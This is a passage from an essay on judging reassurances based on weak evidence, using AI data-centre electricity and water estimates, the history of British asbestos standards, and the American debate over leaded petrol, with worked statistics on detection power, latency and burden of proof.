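The forecast failed badly. NASEO (2026), an association of US state energy officials, compares it with 2010, when data centres used about 2% of US electricity. In December 2024 researchers at Koomey's old laboratory estimated that data centres had used 4.4% in 2023, and projected between 6.7% and 12% by 2028, largely because of AI. Data centres alone were therefore using more than twice the share that Koomey's group had found for all office equipment in 2000. The group's 2% was a sound measurement for 2000, but repeating it today as evidence that computers use little electricity would be complacent. Huber and Mills were still wrong about how much electricity computers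 used in 1999, and the date in their forecast was wrong by many years at least.

### AI and water

In her book *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao wrote that a data centre Google had proposed in Cerrillos, Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the district's 88,000 residents. Masley (2025), in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, calculated that this implied each resident used 0.2 litres a day, about a tenth of what an adult needs to drink. Hao (2025) then traced the mistake to a government document that gave cubic metres as litres, which made the residents' use a thousand times too small. The corrected figures are 5.33 billion litres a year for the data centre and 5.10 billion for the residents, so the data centre could use slightly more than they do.

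Masley and Hao still disagree about the 5.33 billion figure. It is the most water Google would have been allowed to draw, and Masley points out that a Google site in Oregon with a similar permit used only about 20% of its allowance. Hao replies that any discount would be speculation and that companies sometimes ask for more water later, as Amazon did in Spain. Her wording, "could use", is justified, but readers will probably take the number as a forecast. An upper bound can show that a harm is small if the bound is low enough, but it can't show that the harm is large.

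Masley estimates that the data centre would have added about 3% to demand on a water system serving 650,000 people. He gives a million gallons a day as 1.77 billion litres a year, but it is about 1.4 billion. The corrected share is about 2.6%, which does not change his conclusion.

He also found that Hao had confused two measures of water use. She wrote in her book that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027, but in the study she cited, this was the projected amount withdrawn, most of which power stations return to its source. The projected loss to evaporation was about a tenth as much. Hao has corrected this too.

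Willison (2025) quotes Masley's estimate that all US data centres accounted for about 0.2% of the country's freshwater consumption in 2023. That is good evidence against the claim that AI is draining the country's water, but it doesn't show that a particular town has water to spare. Cerrillos was nine years into a drought when Google applied. The national share could also become outdated, as the 2% figure for electricity did.

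Anyone checking whether it has would need current figures from the companies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that concerns about data centres' water use don't hold up to scrutiny, but Becker (2026), in *Is Sam Altman right that almonds use more water than ChatGPT queries?*, reports that AI companies are fighting legislation that would make them disclose how much they use.

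## When no evidence of harm means little: asbestos

Masley and Hao could argue about a data centre's water use because a document gave the figures. Many reassurances rely on weaker evidence, a study that found no harm. The strength of that reassurance depends on the study's detection power, the chance that it would have found a harm of a given size if the harm existed. The same is true of an AI safety test that finds no problems.

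For much of the twentieth century, British officials and companies were reassured by such findings about asbestos, a fibrous mineral that does not burn. Its dust causes asbestosis (scarring of the lungs), lung cancer, and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. All three take years or decades to appear.

### The rule of three

Suppose the solvent in the school desks causes a rare lung disease that nothing else causes, and doctors examine 300 pupils and find no cases. If each pupil's risk is p, the chance that none of n pupils has the disease is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, the largest risk reasonably consistent with finding no cases. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

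For 300 pupils the limit is 1%, or up to 2,000 cases among the 200,000 pupils who use the desks. If the true risk were one in 5,000, there would be 40 cases in the country, and the doctors would have a 6% chance of seeing any of them. They would have to examine about 15,000 pupils to raise that chance to 95%.

The rule covers only harm that has already had time to appear, so a long latency, the gap between exposure and disease, can defeat even a large study. Peto, Seidman and Selikoff (1982), in *Mesothelioma mortality in asbestos workers*, found that the death rate from mesothelioma rises with the third or fourth power of the time since a worker first met asbestos. Take 1,000 people who start work together, 50 of whom will die of the disease within 40 years. Using the third power, and ignoring deaths from other causes, the toll builds up like this:

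| Years since first exposure | Expected deaths so far |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 3 |
| 30 | 16 |
| 40 | 50 |

After ten years, researchers would most likely find no deaths at all. The rule of three would then give an upper limit of three in 1,000 for the risk of death. That limit is correct for the first ten years but about 17 times too low for the first 40.

### From the first warnings to the 1930 report

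The European Environment Agency dates the first clear and credible warning about asbestos to 1898, when Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that the dust had sharp, jagged particles and injured workers who breathed it. *The British approach to asbestos standard setting* (Greenberg, 2004) lists further accounts of severe lung disease from England in 1906, France in 1907 and Italy in 1908. *Protecting the Workers* (Tweedale and Hansen) reports that a London doctor, Montague Murray, diagnosed the first fatal case of asbestosis in 1899 and later described it to a government enquiry, but few people took an interest. The patient had told Murray that he was the only one still alive of ten people who had worked in the same room.

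The government's Factory Department surveyed the asbestos industry in 1910 and 1911 and found no evidence of a serious hazard. The industry was only about 30 years old and still growing, so the inspectors would have met mostly recent recruits. In 1912 a Sheffield professor found that inhaled asbestos caused mild scarring in animals. But the Department did not investigate again until 1928, when a hospital treated an asbestos worker whose scarred lungs had no other explanation.

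The doctor E. R. A. Merewether and the engineer C. W. Price then carried out the second survey. Merewether and Price (1930), in *Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs*, left out people whose earlier jobs might have damaged their lungs, which gave them 363 workers. Of these, 95 had scarring caused by asbestos, and the share rose steeply with years of work:

| Years employed | Workers examined | With scarring | Share |
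|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 89 | 0 | 0% |
| 5–9 | 141 | 36 | 26% |
| 10–14 | 84 | 27 | 32% |
| 15–19 | 28 | 15 | 54% |
| 20 or more | 21 | 17 | 81% |

A doctor who had examined only the first group would have found 89 healthy people and could have calculated an upper limit of about 3% on the rate of disease. Sorting workers by years of work revealed the danger, and would also have shown how little the doctor could conclude from newcomers alone.

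All but one of the people Merewether and Price examined were at work on the day, so their survey missed anyone who had died or become too breathless to work. This is survivor bias, and it makes a dangerous workplace look safer. If a factory hires 100 men, 20 fall ill and 15 of those leave, a doctor who visits later will find five sick men among 85, or 6% instead of 20%. Because the bias hides disease, it gave no reason to doubt the disease that Merewether and Price found, though it would have been a good reason to doubt a survey that found none.

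They also noticed that spinners, who worked in less dust, fell ill less often and more slowly than other workers. They concluded that factories had to bring dust below the level in the spinning rooms. The government issued dust regulations in 1931, which took effect the next year.

### Doll's long-serving men

Doctors in England, Germany and America reported lung cancers among asbestos workers from 1935. Greenberg (1999), in *A study of lung cancer mortality in asbestos workers*, writes that German scientists agreed by 1943 that asbestos was the cause, and that the German government began compensating workers who had both asbestosis and lung cancer that year. But case reports cannot show how much higher than normal a risk is, and many doctors outside Germany were unconvinced.

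In 1953 Turner Brothers Asbestos, part of Britain's largest asbestos group, asked the epidemiologist Richard Doll to measure the risk. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* summarises his results. Doll followed 113 men who had worked for 20 years or more in areas where they could breathe in asbestos. He counted 39 deaths, where he expected 15.4 from the death rates of British men in general, and 11 deaths from lung cancer, where he expected 0.8. The group was small, but Doll had chosen men who had worked there long enough for a slow disease to appear.

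His study had almost no power to show whether the 1931 regulations had removed the danger. According to *Summary of asbestos cohort study design characteristics*, men had to complete 20 years of work by 1953 to be included, so even the newest had started by 1933 and almost none had worked only under the new rules. Tweedale (2007), in *The Rochdale Asbestos Cancer Studies and the Politics of Epidemiology*, writes that the published paper nevertheless suggested that the lung cancer hazard at the factory had gone. Doll had added this suggestion after the company tried to stop the paper. Some historians suspect that it was a concession, although he did publish against the company's wishes.

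By 1961 the study had only 198 men with 20 or more years' service. In a 1965 update, Doll and the company's doctors wrote that the hazards might have been "completely eliminated", but that "it is not now possible to assert this with confidence". Tweedale writes that the company preferred the first half of the sentence. The caveat about Germany in the British migration forecast was also neglected.

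### Wagner's cases and Selikoff's insulators

In 1960 the pathologist J. C. Wagner and two colleagues described 33 people in South Africa with mesothelioma. All but one had probably been exposed to crocidolite, or blue asbestos. Most had been exposed in the hills where it was mined, and some had only lived nearby. Wagner had no comparison group, but the disease is so rare in people who have not been exposed to asbestos that 33 cases around one mining district were strong evidence of a link.

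In 1973 the International Agency for Research on Cancer published the papers of a conference on asbestos, and its editors put the delay between exposure and mesothelioma at about forty years, sometimes after only slight exposure (IARC, 1973). Gadian (1968) had given the same figure in *Asbestos—A New Hazard*, where he also wrote that the 1931 regulations had largely succeeded. That may have been a fair view of asbestosis, but the first people hired under the regulations would not reach the forty-year mark until 1972, so he could not have known whether the regulations had succeeded against mesothelioma.

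Insulation workers, who wrapped pipes and boilers in asbestos, provide the clearest contrast between a weak study and a strong one. During the Second World War, researchers examined more than a thousand pipe coverers in American shipyards. *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States* recounts that they found three cases of asbestosis and judged the work safe, although most of the men had been exposed for less than five years. Merewether and Price had surveyed a different trade, but none of their textile workers with less than five years' service had been ill.

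The New York physician Irving Selikoff instead used a union's membership list to trace 632 insulators who had entered the trade before 1943, and followed them to the end of 1962 (Selikoff 1964). Forty-five had died of cancer of the lung or pleura, the lining of the lungs, when 6.6 such deaths were expected. The list included men who had since changed employers, retired or died, so those who left work because of illness were still counted. By the end of 1962, at least 20 years had passed since each man entered the trade.

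### The British standard of 1968

By 1968, researchers had shown that asbestos disease took decades to develop, and Selikoff had shown how to count it. That year a committee of the British Occupational Hygiene Society recommended a limit for dust in factories. Tweedale writes that its members were mostly doctors and scientists from industry. The committee based the limit on 290 men working at Rochdale, all hired after January 1933. Their employer supplied both the medical findings and the estimates of how much dust each man had breathed.

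Eight of the 290 men had signs of asbestos disease on X-ray, and 16 had rales, crackling sounds in the lungs that are among its earliest signs. The committee added up each man's exposure in fibre-years, meaning fibres per cubic centimetre of air multiplied by years of work. It concluded that a worker exposed to 100 fibre-years would have less than a 1% chance of developing even rales. That total is equivalent to two fibres per cubic centimetre for 50 years, and the government adopted the two-fibre figure, with minor changes, in 1969.

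The weak step was the move from these 290 men to a whole working life:

- **Leavers and the dead.** The men were current employees, so anyone who had left sick or died was missing, as in 1930.
- **Recent recruits.** Of the 290, 172 had worked there for 20 years or less and only 13 for 30 years or more. Even if all 13 had been perfectly healthy, the true risk after 30 years could have been one in five.
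- **Fifty years of dust.** Nobody hired after January 1933 had worked for more than 35 years. The committee got to 50 by treating 25 years at four fibres as equal to 50 years at two. But a man in the second job has 25 more years in which his lungs can scar.
- **Cancer.** The committee admitted that nobody knew how cancer risk varied with dose and said that it could not name a level free of that risk. People who later called two fibres "safe" dropped this warning.

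The dust estimates were doubtful too. Tweedale notes that a Rochdale study published in 1968 reported no more than eight fibres per cubic centimetre, while the company's papers recorded far higher levels. If the committee's figures were also too low, they made asbestos look more dangerous per fibre than it was, so this mistake would have led to a stricter limit.

### What the follow-up found

Hilton Lewinsohn, the company's doctor, reported X-rays of the factory's men taken in December 1970. Of the 114 men with 20 to 29 years of exposure, who had started in the 1940s, 21 (18%) had lung scarring consistent with asbestos. The rate among the committee's 290 had been 3%. At the 1972 conference S. Holmes, who worked for Turner Brothers at Rochdale, conceded that the data behind the standard had been inadequate even for preventing asbestosis.

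The company had by then asked Doll to resume his study of deaths, and the statistician Julian Peto gradually took it over. Their first result, *A mortality study among workers in an English asbestos factory* (1977), covered 963 people who had started work in 1933 or later. With 8.5 more years of follow-up, they counted 31 deaths from lung cancer, when they expected 19.3, and five from mesothelioma. They noted that the earlier report had shown little excess in this group but included a warning against firm conclusions, because asbestos would cause few cancers in the first 20 years.

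The longer follow-up also helped because more deaths had occurred. The 31 lung cancers were about 60% more than the 19.3 expected. If a study expected only five, the same excess would bring the average to eight, but researchers would need at least ten to rule out chance at the usual 5% level. They would see that many 28% of the time. With 19.3 expected, they could rule out chance about 73% of the time.

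Peto then tested the standard of two fibres per cubic centimetre. In The Lancet in 1978, he assumed that excess cancer deaths rise in proportion to dust exposure, and estimated that about 10% of male asbestos workers might eventually die of asbestos disease after 50 years at that level. The committee had promised that fewer than 1% would develop even the first signs. Peto warned that his numbers were small and came from a single factory. Turner Brothers, which had a say over what he published, argued that past dust levels had been higher than he thought, which would have made the standard look safer.

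Tweedale found that Peto privately called the standard "wildly wrong" and later regretted making the point "far too obliquely" in print. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, had applied the same two-fibre limit since 1976. OSHA (1983) decided that workers exposed at the levels it allowed faced a "grave danger" of incurable cancer and asbestosis, and issued an emergency limit of half a fibre.

Doll still thought the remaining risk acceptable. In 1982 he told the Rochdale workers that a working life at the factory carried a 2.5% risk, which he compared to a 40–1 outsider at the races. He also expressed it as an average of three months of life lost per worker. That figure is easier to dismiss because it spreads the ten years that one worker would lose across 39 others who would lose nothing.

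### White asbestos and people outside the factories

Most of the asbestos at Rochdale was chrysotile, or white asbestos, which the industry considered much safer than blue. When Peto's work began to link chrysotile to mesothelioma, the company rechecked its records and found that it had used some blue asbestos after all. Whether chrysotile itself caused mesothelioma remained an open question for decades, partly because a common way of measuring past exposure, counting fibres in lung tissue, is very poor at detecting chrysotile. Lungs clear half of it within a few months. If the half-life is six months, about a millionth is left after ten years.

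An industry body, the International Chrysotile Association, nonetheless advertised one such study as proof that chrysotile played a negligible part in British lung disease. The researchers objected in *Authors' reply to letters from Egilman et al and Oliver et al* (Peto, Gilham and colleagues, 2016). They explained that their samples contained almost no chrysotile because the lungs clear it quickly, so the samples cannot show how much harm it did. They did think the other kinds of asbestos in the same lungs provided strong evidence that chrysotile had not caused a large proportion of British mesotheliomas.

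The Rochdale studies had a larger gap, because they left out everyone exposed to asbestos elsewhere. Selikoff had warned in 1964 that the fibres "do not respect job classifications", and he named electricians, plumbers and carpenters among those at risk. In 1981 Nancy Tait, whose husband had died of mesothelioma after working as a telephone engineer, helped to document 27 patients with the disease at a London hospital, none of whom had reported working for an asbestos manufacturer.

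Tait forecast about 75,000 asbestos deaths in Britain over 30 years. The epidemiologist Richard Peto, Julian's brother, had projected 50,000, and Doll and Julian Peto thought even that too high. In a letter to the company, Julian Peto called Tait's evidence "worthless" for estimating the size of the risk in particular jobs. He was right that 27 patients from one hospital cannot give a rate, but they showed that a study confined to factories would miss many of the victims. A 1985 government report by Doll and Julian Peto put deaths from indirect exposure in buildings at no more than one a year and did not estimate the risk to the people who built and repaired them.

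Ten years later Peto published new projections with government statisticians. He now expected mesothelioma deaths to peak around 2020 at about 3,000 men a year. His projected total was at least three or four times the 50,000 he had once thought too high. A quarter of the deaths he studied were among building and maintenance workers. Peto agreed that concentrating on factories had been a mistake, but said this was clear only in hindsight.

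### Hindsight and the checks people could have made

Some historians defend the earlier decisions on the same ground. Bartrip argues in *Too Little, Too Late* that hindsight has dominated histories of the 1931 regulations. Tweedale and Hansen reply that medical knowledge went back to Murray's patient and grew markedly during the 1920s. Tweedale's later work draws on company archives that American lawsuits brought to light. They show that the company resisted publishing bad news.

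Bartrip's argument is fairly strong for the years up to 1931. Before 1928 the Factory Department knew of only two deaths that experts had linked to asbestos, and one of the two people also had tuberculosis. Once it had a clear case, it ordered a survey, and regulations followed within about three years. They partly worked, since the 1977 study found much less disease among people hired after 1932 than among those hired before. Most of the delay came between 1898 and 1928.

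It is much harder to defend the 1968 standard this way, or the later neglect of building workers, because researchers had already made most of the necessary checks in public:

| Check | Who had made it by 1968 |
|---|---|
| Sort workers by years of exposure | Merewether and Price, 1930 |
| Follow everyone on a list, including leavers and the dead | Selikoff, 1964 |
| Treat a clean cancer result as weak until 20 years have passed | Doll and the company's doctors, in their own reports |
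| Look for disease outside the factories | Wagner, 1960; Selikoff, 1964 |

Other facts were not available at the time. Nobody had reliable dust measurements from before the 1960s or knew how many former employees had smoked, and nobody could yet count the mesotheliomas among people first exposed after 1932. The hygiene committee said that it did not know enough about cancer to name a safe level. It could have said the same about 50 years of exposure at two fibres, since none of the 290 men it studied had worked in those conditions.

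## Who has to prove what: leaded petrol

A burden of proof determines which side must supply evidence and what happens while evidence is lacking. People usually argue about the first part, but the second can matter more. British asbestos factories, for example, kept running while researchers found out what the 1968 dust limit would do to workers' lungs. Or suppose nobody has tested the glue in new school desks. If parents must prove it dangerous, children sit at the desks in the meantime, but if the manufacturer must prove it safe, the desks stay in a warehouse, even though the evidence is the same.

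In the United States, people who thought leaded petrol was dangerous carried the burden of proof for about fifty years, during which it stayed on sale.

### The deaths and the conference

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from "knocking", the rattle of fuel burning too fast. This allowed manufacturers to build more powerful engines. Doctors already knew that lead was a poison, and in 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang in the air of busy streets. The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked the makers about the danger. Midgley replied that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect, although "no actual experimental data has been taken". *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz) reports that officials had considered running their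 own tests, but one director objected that these might take a year and that ordinary use would show whether there was a risk.

Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923. General Motors paid the government's Bureau of Mines to experiment on animals, and by 1924 the contract let the Ethyl Corporation, set up by General Motors and its partners to sell the additive, approve the findings before publication. That October, of the 49 workers at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey, five died of lead poisoning and 35 more fell seriously ill. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau announced that exhaust fumes posed little danger to the public. Critics said the Bureau had used too few animals for too short a time, and New York City and many other places banned leaded petrol.

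The factory deaths were weak evidence about the danger of exhaust in the streets, because the workers had handled the concentrated additive, while petrol contained about one part of lead in 1,300. Inferring one danger from the other repeated the mistake of the journalist who applied factory asthma rates to classrooms. But the lack of good evidence was a reason to test the exhaust, and Midgley had not done so.

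Cumming called a conference for 20 May 1925, and Ethyl suspended sales two weeks beforehand. The US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) reports an estimate by Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, based on measurements of exhaust gas in New York. He estimated that a man who spent ten hours a day in heavy traffic would inhale about half a milligram of lead, half the daily amount that an authority on poisons thought almost certain to cause illness. His figure implies roughly 100 micrograms of lead in each cubic metre of air. City air in the 1960s contained a little over one microgram, so his estimate was probably far too high, even allowing for the worse air beside a busy road. He was still right that leaded petrol would do widespread harm.

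Robert Kehoe, a Cincinnati physician who advised Ethyl, promised that if anyone showed an actual hazard to the public, sales would stop "from that moment". Until then, he said, nobody should discard so valuable a material "on the basis of opinions". M. DeM. Touart, who had treated the poisoned workers, wanted leaded petrol off the market until someone had conclusively shown that it was not poisonous.

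Most of the health officials sided with Kehoe. Henry Vaughan, president of the American Public Health Association, saw nothing in the statistics of large cities to justify a ban. Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio health department thought that 27 months of sales should have revealed any poisonings. Neither argument could rule out a poison that builds up slowly, which city statistics had not been designed to detect.

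### The study of 252 men

The conference asked Cumming to appoint seven scientists, who were to report by January if possible. They studied men in Ohio:

| Group | Men |
|---|---|
| Drivers using leaded petrol | 77 |
| Drivers using unleaded petrol | 36 |
| Garage workers handling leaded petrol | 57 |
| Garage workers handling unleaded petrol | 21 |
| Factory workers with heavy exposure to lead dust | 61 |

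Only the 134 men in the first and third groups could show what leaded petrol did to its users, and none of them had used it for much more than two years. Even if all 134 had been healthy, by the rule of three the study could not have ruled out a risk of about 2% over that period. The study included no children.

Howell, Chesley and colleagues (1926), in *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health*, found "no good grounds" for a ban, provided that the authorities regulated how companies distributed and used the petrol. They wrote that they had studied few people for a short time, and that longer experience might show that even slight storage of lead in the body causes disease. They said the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and asked for public money to continue it.

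The Public Health Service recommended a maximum amount of additive per gallon, which Ethyl accepted, but it never carried out the longer study. Kehoe argued that since the committee had found no immediate danger, industry should pay for further research. Sales resumed in 1926. The committee had reasoned carefully from poor data, but its conclusion depended on research that nobody then did.

### Kehoe's rule as an argument

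Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, follows the historian Alan Loeb in treating Kehoe's promise as a rule that governed American policy on lead for decades. With the claims that Kehoe added later, it amounts to this argument:

1. Nobody has proved that lead harms people at the levels the public meets.
2. Some lead in the body is natural.
3. Below a threshold, lead is harmless.
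4. Therefore sales should continue until somebody shows harm.

The first premise was true in 1925, but it supports the conclusion only if waiting does little harm or if researchers have looked hard enough that they would have found any harm. The case for continued sales therefore depended on the second and third premises, and both were wrong in the sense Kehoe needed.

### How Kehoe arrived at "natural"

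Kehoe told the conference that people with no known industrial exposure excreted as much lead as men who had experimented with the additive, so he thought the amounts unimportant. Two other scientists immediately objected. Frederick Flinn of Columbia University said that lead was not commonly found in normal people. Joseph Aub of Harvard had tested bones from 26 amputees and found no lead in ten of them. Most of the others had been exposed to lead earlier in life.

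Kehoe was closer to the truth than Aub on this point, because chemists with better methods later found lead in practically everyone. But he went on to infer that the lead must be natural because everyone had it.

Kehoe's comparison groups hid the mistake. In one early study he compared men who handled tetraethyl lead with men who had other jobs in the same Dayton plant and breathed some of the same air. After critics complained, he went to a remote farming village outside Mexico City and tested the residents, their food and their tableware. He found lead in both the people and their dishes, but concluded that lead was a normal part of the human body. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, writes that Mexican tableware is a well-known source of lead and that Kehoe dismissed the finding about the dishes.

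A contaminated comparison group makes a harm look smaller than it is. Suppose an unexposed person has one unit of lead, a villager who eats from leaded dishes has 50, and a factory worker has 60. If we treat the villager as normal, the worker seems to have only 20% too much lead, but he has 60 times the natural amount. Any illness that lead causes in both men will look like ordinary ill health.

### Patterson's baseline

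Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, found the real baseline for lead through his work on the age of the Earth. In the 1950s he used the slow decay of uranium into lead to date the Earth at 4.55 billion years. The work required extremely pure samples, but lead kept getting into them, so he set out to learn where it came from.

According to Caltech, Patterson and a colleague found plenty of lead at the surface of the sea off southern California and much less below. This suggested that the lead was recent and had come from the air, since old lead from rocks would have mixed into the deep water. They then collected snow at 7,000 feet on Mount Lassen, in northern California, and found 10 to 100 times more contamination than at sea. Lead has several isotopes, atoms of slightly different weight, and their proportions vary with the ore. The proportions in the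 snow matched those in air from Los Angeles, 500 miles away, and petrol from San Diego, but not those in prehistoric sediments.

In 1965 Patterson published estimates of how much lead people would carry without industry. He put the typical American's burden at about 100 times the natural level. (One later history also gives a figure of 600, but the other accounts agree on 100.) He suggested that scientists call the lead in modern bodies "typical" and keep the word "natural" for levels before human pollution. The difference shows in the amount of lead in a decilitre of blood, which weighs about 100 grams:

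| Level | Micrograms of lead per decilitre |
|---|---|
| Natural level implied by Patterson's ratio | About 0.2 |
| Americans outside cities, 1960s | 11 |
| Americans in cities, 1960s | 17 |
| Kehoe's threshold for poisoning in young children | 80 |

A city dweller had a wide margin of safety by Kehoe's threshold, but by Patterson's baseline the same person had about 85 times the natural amount of lead and was a fifth of the way to a level at which doctors saw children fall seriously ill.

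Patterson had removed the main reason for thinking typical levels safe, but he had not shown that they did harm, since people can carry unnatural amounts of a substance without being hurt by it. He argued that poisoning is a continuum, with classical lead poisoning at one end, and that most Americans were probably somewhere along it. Even Needleman, who admired him, calls a later version of this claim "semi-scientific". The next step was to measure the effects of typical levels.

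### Harm below the threshold

Kehoe defined lead poisoning by its clinical symptoms, so he found no poisoning at levels too low to cause them. A threshold based on symptoms cannot rule out damage that a doctor would not notice in a single patient. As early as 1943, Byers and Lord reported lasting brain damage and antisocial behaviour in children who had supposedly recovered from lead poisoning.

The psychiatrist Herbert Needleman looked for subtler damage in children who had never been ill. Blood mostly reflects recent exposure to lead, so he measured past exposure in milk teeth, which store lead as they grow. In 1979 he and his colleagues reported on children chosen from more than 2,000 who had given teeth. Those with the most lead scored about five points lower on IQ tests than those with the least.

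A small shift in average IQ greatly changes the number of children at the extremes, even if a loss of five points, which industry called insignificant, might matter little to one child. If IQ has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about 2,300 children in every 100,000 score below 70 and as many score above 130. If every child's score fell by five points, about 4,800 would score below 70 and about 1,000 above 130. Doll's average of three months of life lost per asbestos worker concealed the victims in much the same way.

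The strongest scientific objection was that children with more lead often come from poorer homes, which might lower their scores for other reasons. In the early 1990s two psychologists who had worked as expert witnesses for lead companies went further and accused Needleman of misconduct. His university held hearings and cleared him. In *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, a chapter in the European Environment Agency's second volume, Needleman and Gee call the attack on him character assassination. Needleman was not a neutral judge of the attack, but the finding that lead lowers children's scores doesn't depend on his word. In 2005 a large team of researchers, including Needleman, pooled data on seven groups of children from several countries. They found that IQ fell by about six points as blood lead rose from under 1 to 10 micrograms per decilitre, and by less over the next ten. Most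 of the damage occurred far below Kehoe's threshold of 80 micrograms.

Petrol was not the only source of lead, so critics could still ask how much of the damage it caused. The withdrawal of leaded petrol supplied much of the answer. Between 1976 and 1980 American refiners halved their use of lead in petrol, and average blood lead fell by 37%. Average blood lead in American children fell from 13.7 micrograms per decilitre in 1976 to 3.2 in 1991 and 2.0 in 2000. Manufacturers also stopped using lead in food cans and house paint during those years, so petrol does not account for the whole decline. But *Lead in petrol* (1990), a review in a World Health Organization journal, reports that blood lead closely followed petrol use in yearly national surveys. A study in northern Italy also used isotopes to trace lead from petrol into people's bodies.

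Concern about children was one cause of the change, and catalytic converters were another. In 1970 General Motors, which had introduced the lead additive, announced that it would fit converters to new cars. Lead ruins them, so the company now needed unleaded petrol.

### One laboratory

Kehoe's mistakes were ordinary ones that other scientists might have caught within a few years, but they lasted about forty because few others were studying the question. Ethyl, DuPont and General Motors gave $130,000 to start the Kettering Laboratory at the University of Cincinnati and made Kehoe its director. He was also Ethyl's medical director, and the university paid him a dollar a year. Until the 1960s, almost all research on leaded petrol's health effects came from industry, most of it from his laboratory.

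This arrangement made one opinion look like several. In 1930 a British government committee concluded that leaded petrol posed no risk even to traffic policemen, but it had taken advice from Kehoe and Cumming, who by then was recommending the product to health officials abroad. In 1925 the American Journal of Public Health published an unsigned editorial reporting evidence of "complete safety". Rosner (2026), in *Manipulating Science Manipulating Us*, recounts that Hayhurst wrote it while he was a paid consultant to Ethyl and a member of the journal's editorial committee. Rosner has testified for plaintiffs in lead lawsuits, but the journal's editors confirmed Hayhurst's position at the journal and published an apology in 1985.

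The owner of the data can also decide which measurements to compare. In 1966 Kehoe told a Senate subcommittee that Cincinnati's air contained less lead than during the Second World War, despite the growth in traffic. Needleman points out that the early samples came more often from industrial sites. Patterson told the senators that a national monitoring network had recorded an increase in the same city. If Kehoe's laboratory had been the only one sampling the air, the senators could not have known that the fall might have come from a change in where it took its samples.

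Kehoe refereed Patterson's paper and recommended publishing it so that other scientists could see its faults and demolish it. But Patterson then lost a long-standing contract with the Public Health Service and another with the American Petroleum Institute. When the National Academy of Sciences formed a panel on airborne lead in 1970, it left him out and appointed Kehoe as a consultant, along with employees of Ethyl and DuPont. In 1972 the panel reported no conclusive evidence that lead in the air raised lead levels in blood. Patterson sat on the second panel, which published his dissent as a chapter of its report in 1980.

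### Inductive risk

Philosophers of science use the term inductive risk for the argument that how much evidence to demand before acting should depend on how bad each possible mistake would be. Richard Rudner made this argument in 1953 by comparing a drug with a batch of belt buckles. A manufacturer should want to be much surer that the drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that the buckles have no defects.

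Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied that scientists need not accept or reject anything. They can report how probable a harm is and let others weigh the consequences. This is sensible, but it works only if the people who decide ask for a probability. In the 1980s the British government in effect asked a Medical Research Council panel whether the evidence proved that lead was doing children obvious harm. In 1988 the panel answered that it could not conclude that current levels were "definitely harmful", but it thought that reducing them would be prudent.

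A precaution is worth paying for if the chance of the harm is greater than the cost of the precaution divided by the cost of the harm, as in Kamin and Rachlinski's flood example. In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol, which it estimated would use an extra 30,000 barrels of oil a day. The lead industry claimed in an advertisement that the change would waste a million barrels a day. Even at $100 a barrel, many times the price then, the extra oil would cost about $1.1 billion a year by the agency's estimate and $36.5 billion by the industry's. Economists later valued the IQ gains from lower blood lead at $100 billion to $300 billion for each year's births.

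At the lowest of those benefit figures, the agency was right to act if it thought the chance of such a harm was above about 1% with its own oil figure, or 37% with the industry's. Nobody had the benefit figure in 1973, and it includes gains from removing lead from cans and paint. The costs leave out new refinery equipment. Still, requiring certainty would have been right only if the precaution cost about as much as the harm. In 1976 a US appeals court rejected the demand for proof, ruling that regulation under the Clean Air Act "should precede, and hopefully prevent, the perceived harm".

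In 1925 the companies made a ban on leaded petrol look more expensive than it would have been. Frank Howard of Ethyl called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died. Cumming had intended the conference to discuss alternatives, but it hardly did. In 1921 Midgley had driven a car to an engineers' meeting on petrol containing 30% alcohol and praised it for not knocking. Switching to alcohol would still have cost money, since he expected fuel from farm waste to cost two dollars a gallon. But by 1925 he and his employer were saying that no alternative existed, and people who believed them would have overestimated the cost of a ban.

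### When "show me the data" becomes a dismissal

Asking for data is reasonable, as Solow did when he checked the fear of automation against unemployment figures. If Touart meant his rule literally, it was no better than Kehoe's, because nobody can prove that a substance never harms anyone. In 1975 a defender of leaded petrol fairly complained that people who wanted industry to prove the petrol safe did not define "proof".

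Asking for data becomes a complacent dismissal when nobody has to collect the data and delay always favours the same side. Both conditions held for leaded petrol after 1926. Congress had not paid for the study that the committee wanted, the Public Health Service did not carry it out, and no law required Ethyl to do it, so Ethyl kept selling without an answer. Nriagu, following Loeb, points out that Ethyl could hardly lose, because it would have been right to sell lead if lead proved harmless, and proof of harm would take decades. Kehoe's promise to stop at once carried little risk, because his own laboratory produced most of the evidence that could have triggered it. Solow's request was different because the government already published the figures he needed, and he gained nothing by waiting.

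The conference had discussed a better arrangement, a resolution to keep leaded petrol off general sale until the committee reported. A Pennsylvania official objected that the committee could learn nothing about drivers and garage workers if the petrol was unavailable. Henderson answered that selected garages could keep using it as an experiment. Under that arrangement, Ethyl would have wanted the study finished, and the public would have been exposed to much less lead in the meantime. Ethyl's lawyer said it was unfair to compel the company to do what it was already doing voluntarily, and the conference only praised its decision to suspend sales.

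The same test applies to people who raise alarms. If regulators withdraw a product until someone proves it safe, but don't say what proof would be enough or who must provide it, they can keep a harmless product off the market indefinitely. Irradiated food got no new approvals for more than a decade.

Henderson told the conference that if petrol were a food, federal officials would already have authority over what went into it. He asked for a law giving them similar power over other substances, because he was certain that more such cases would come. The conference adopted a resolution that did not mention such a law.

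## Accepting the science and discounting the consequences: climate warnings, 1979 to 1983

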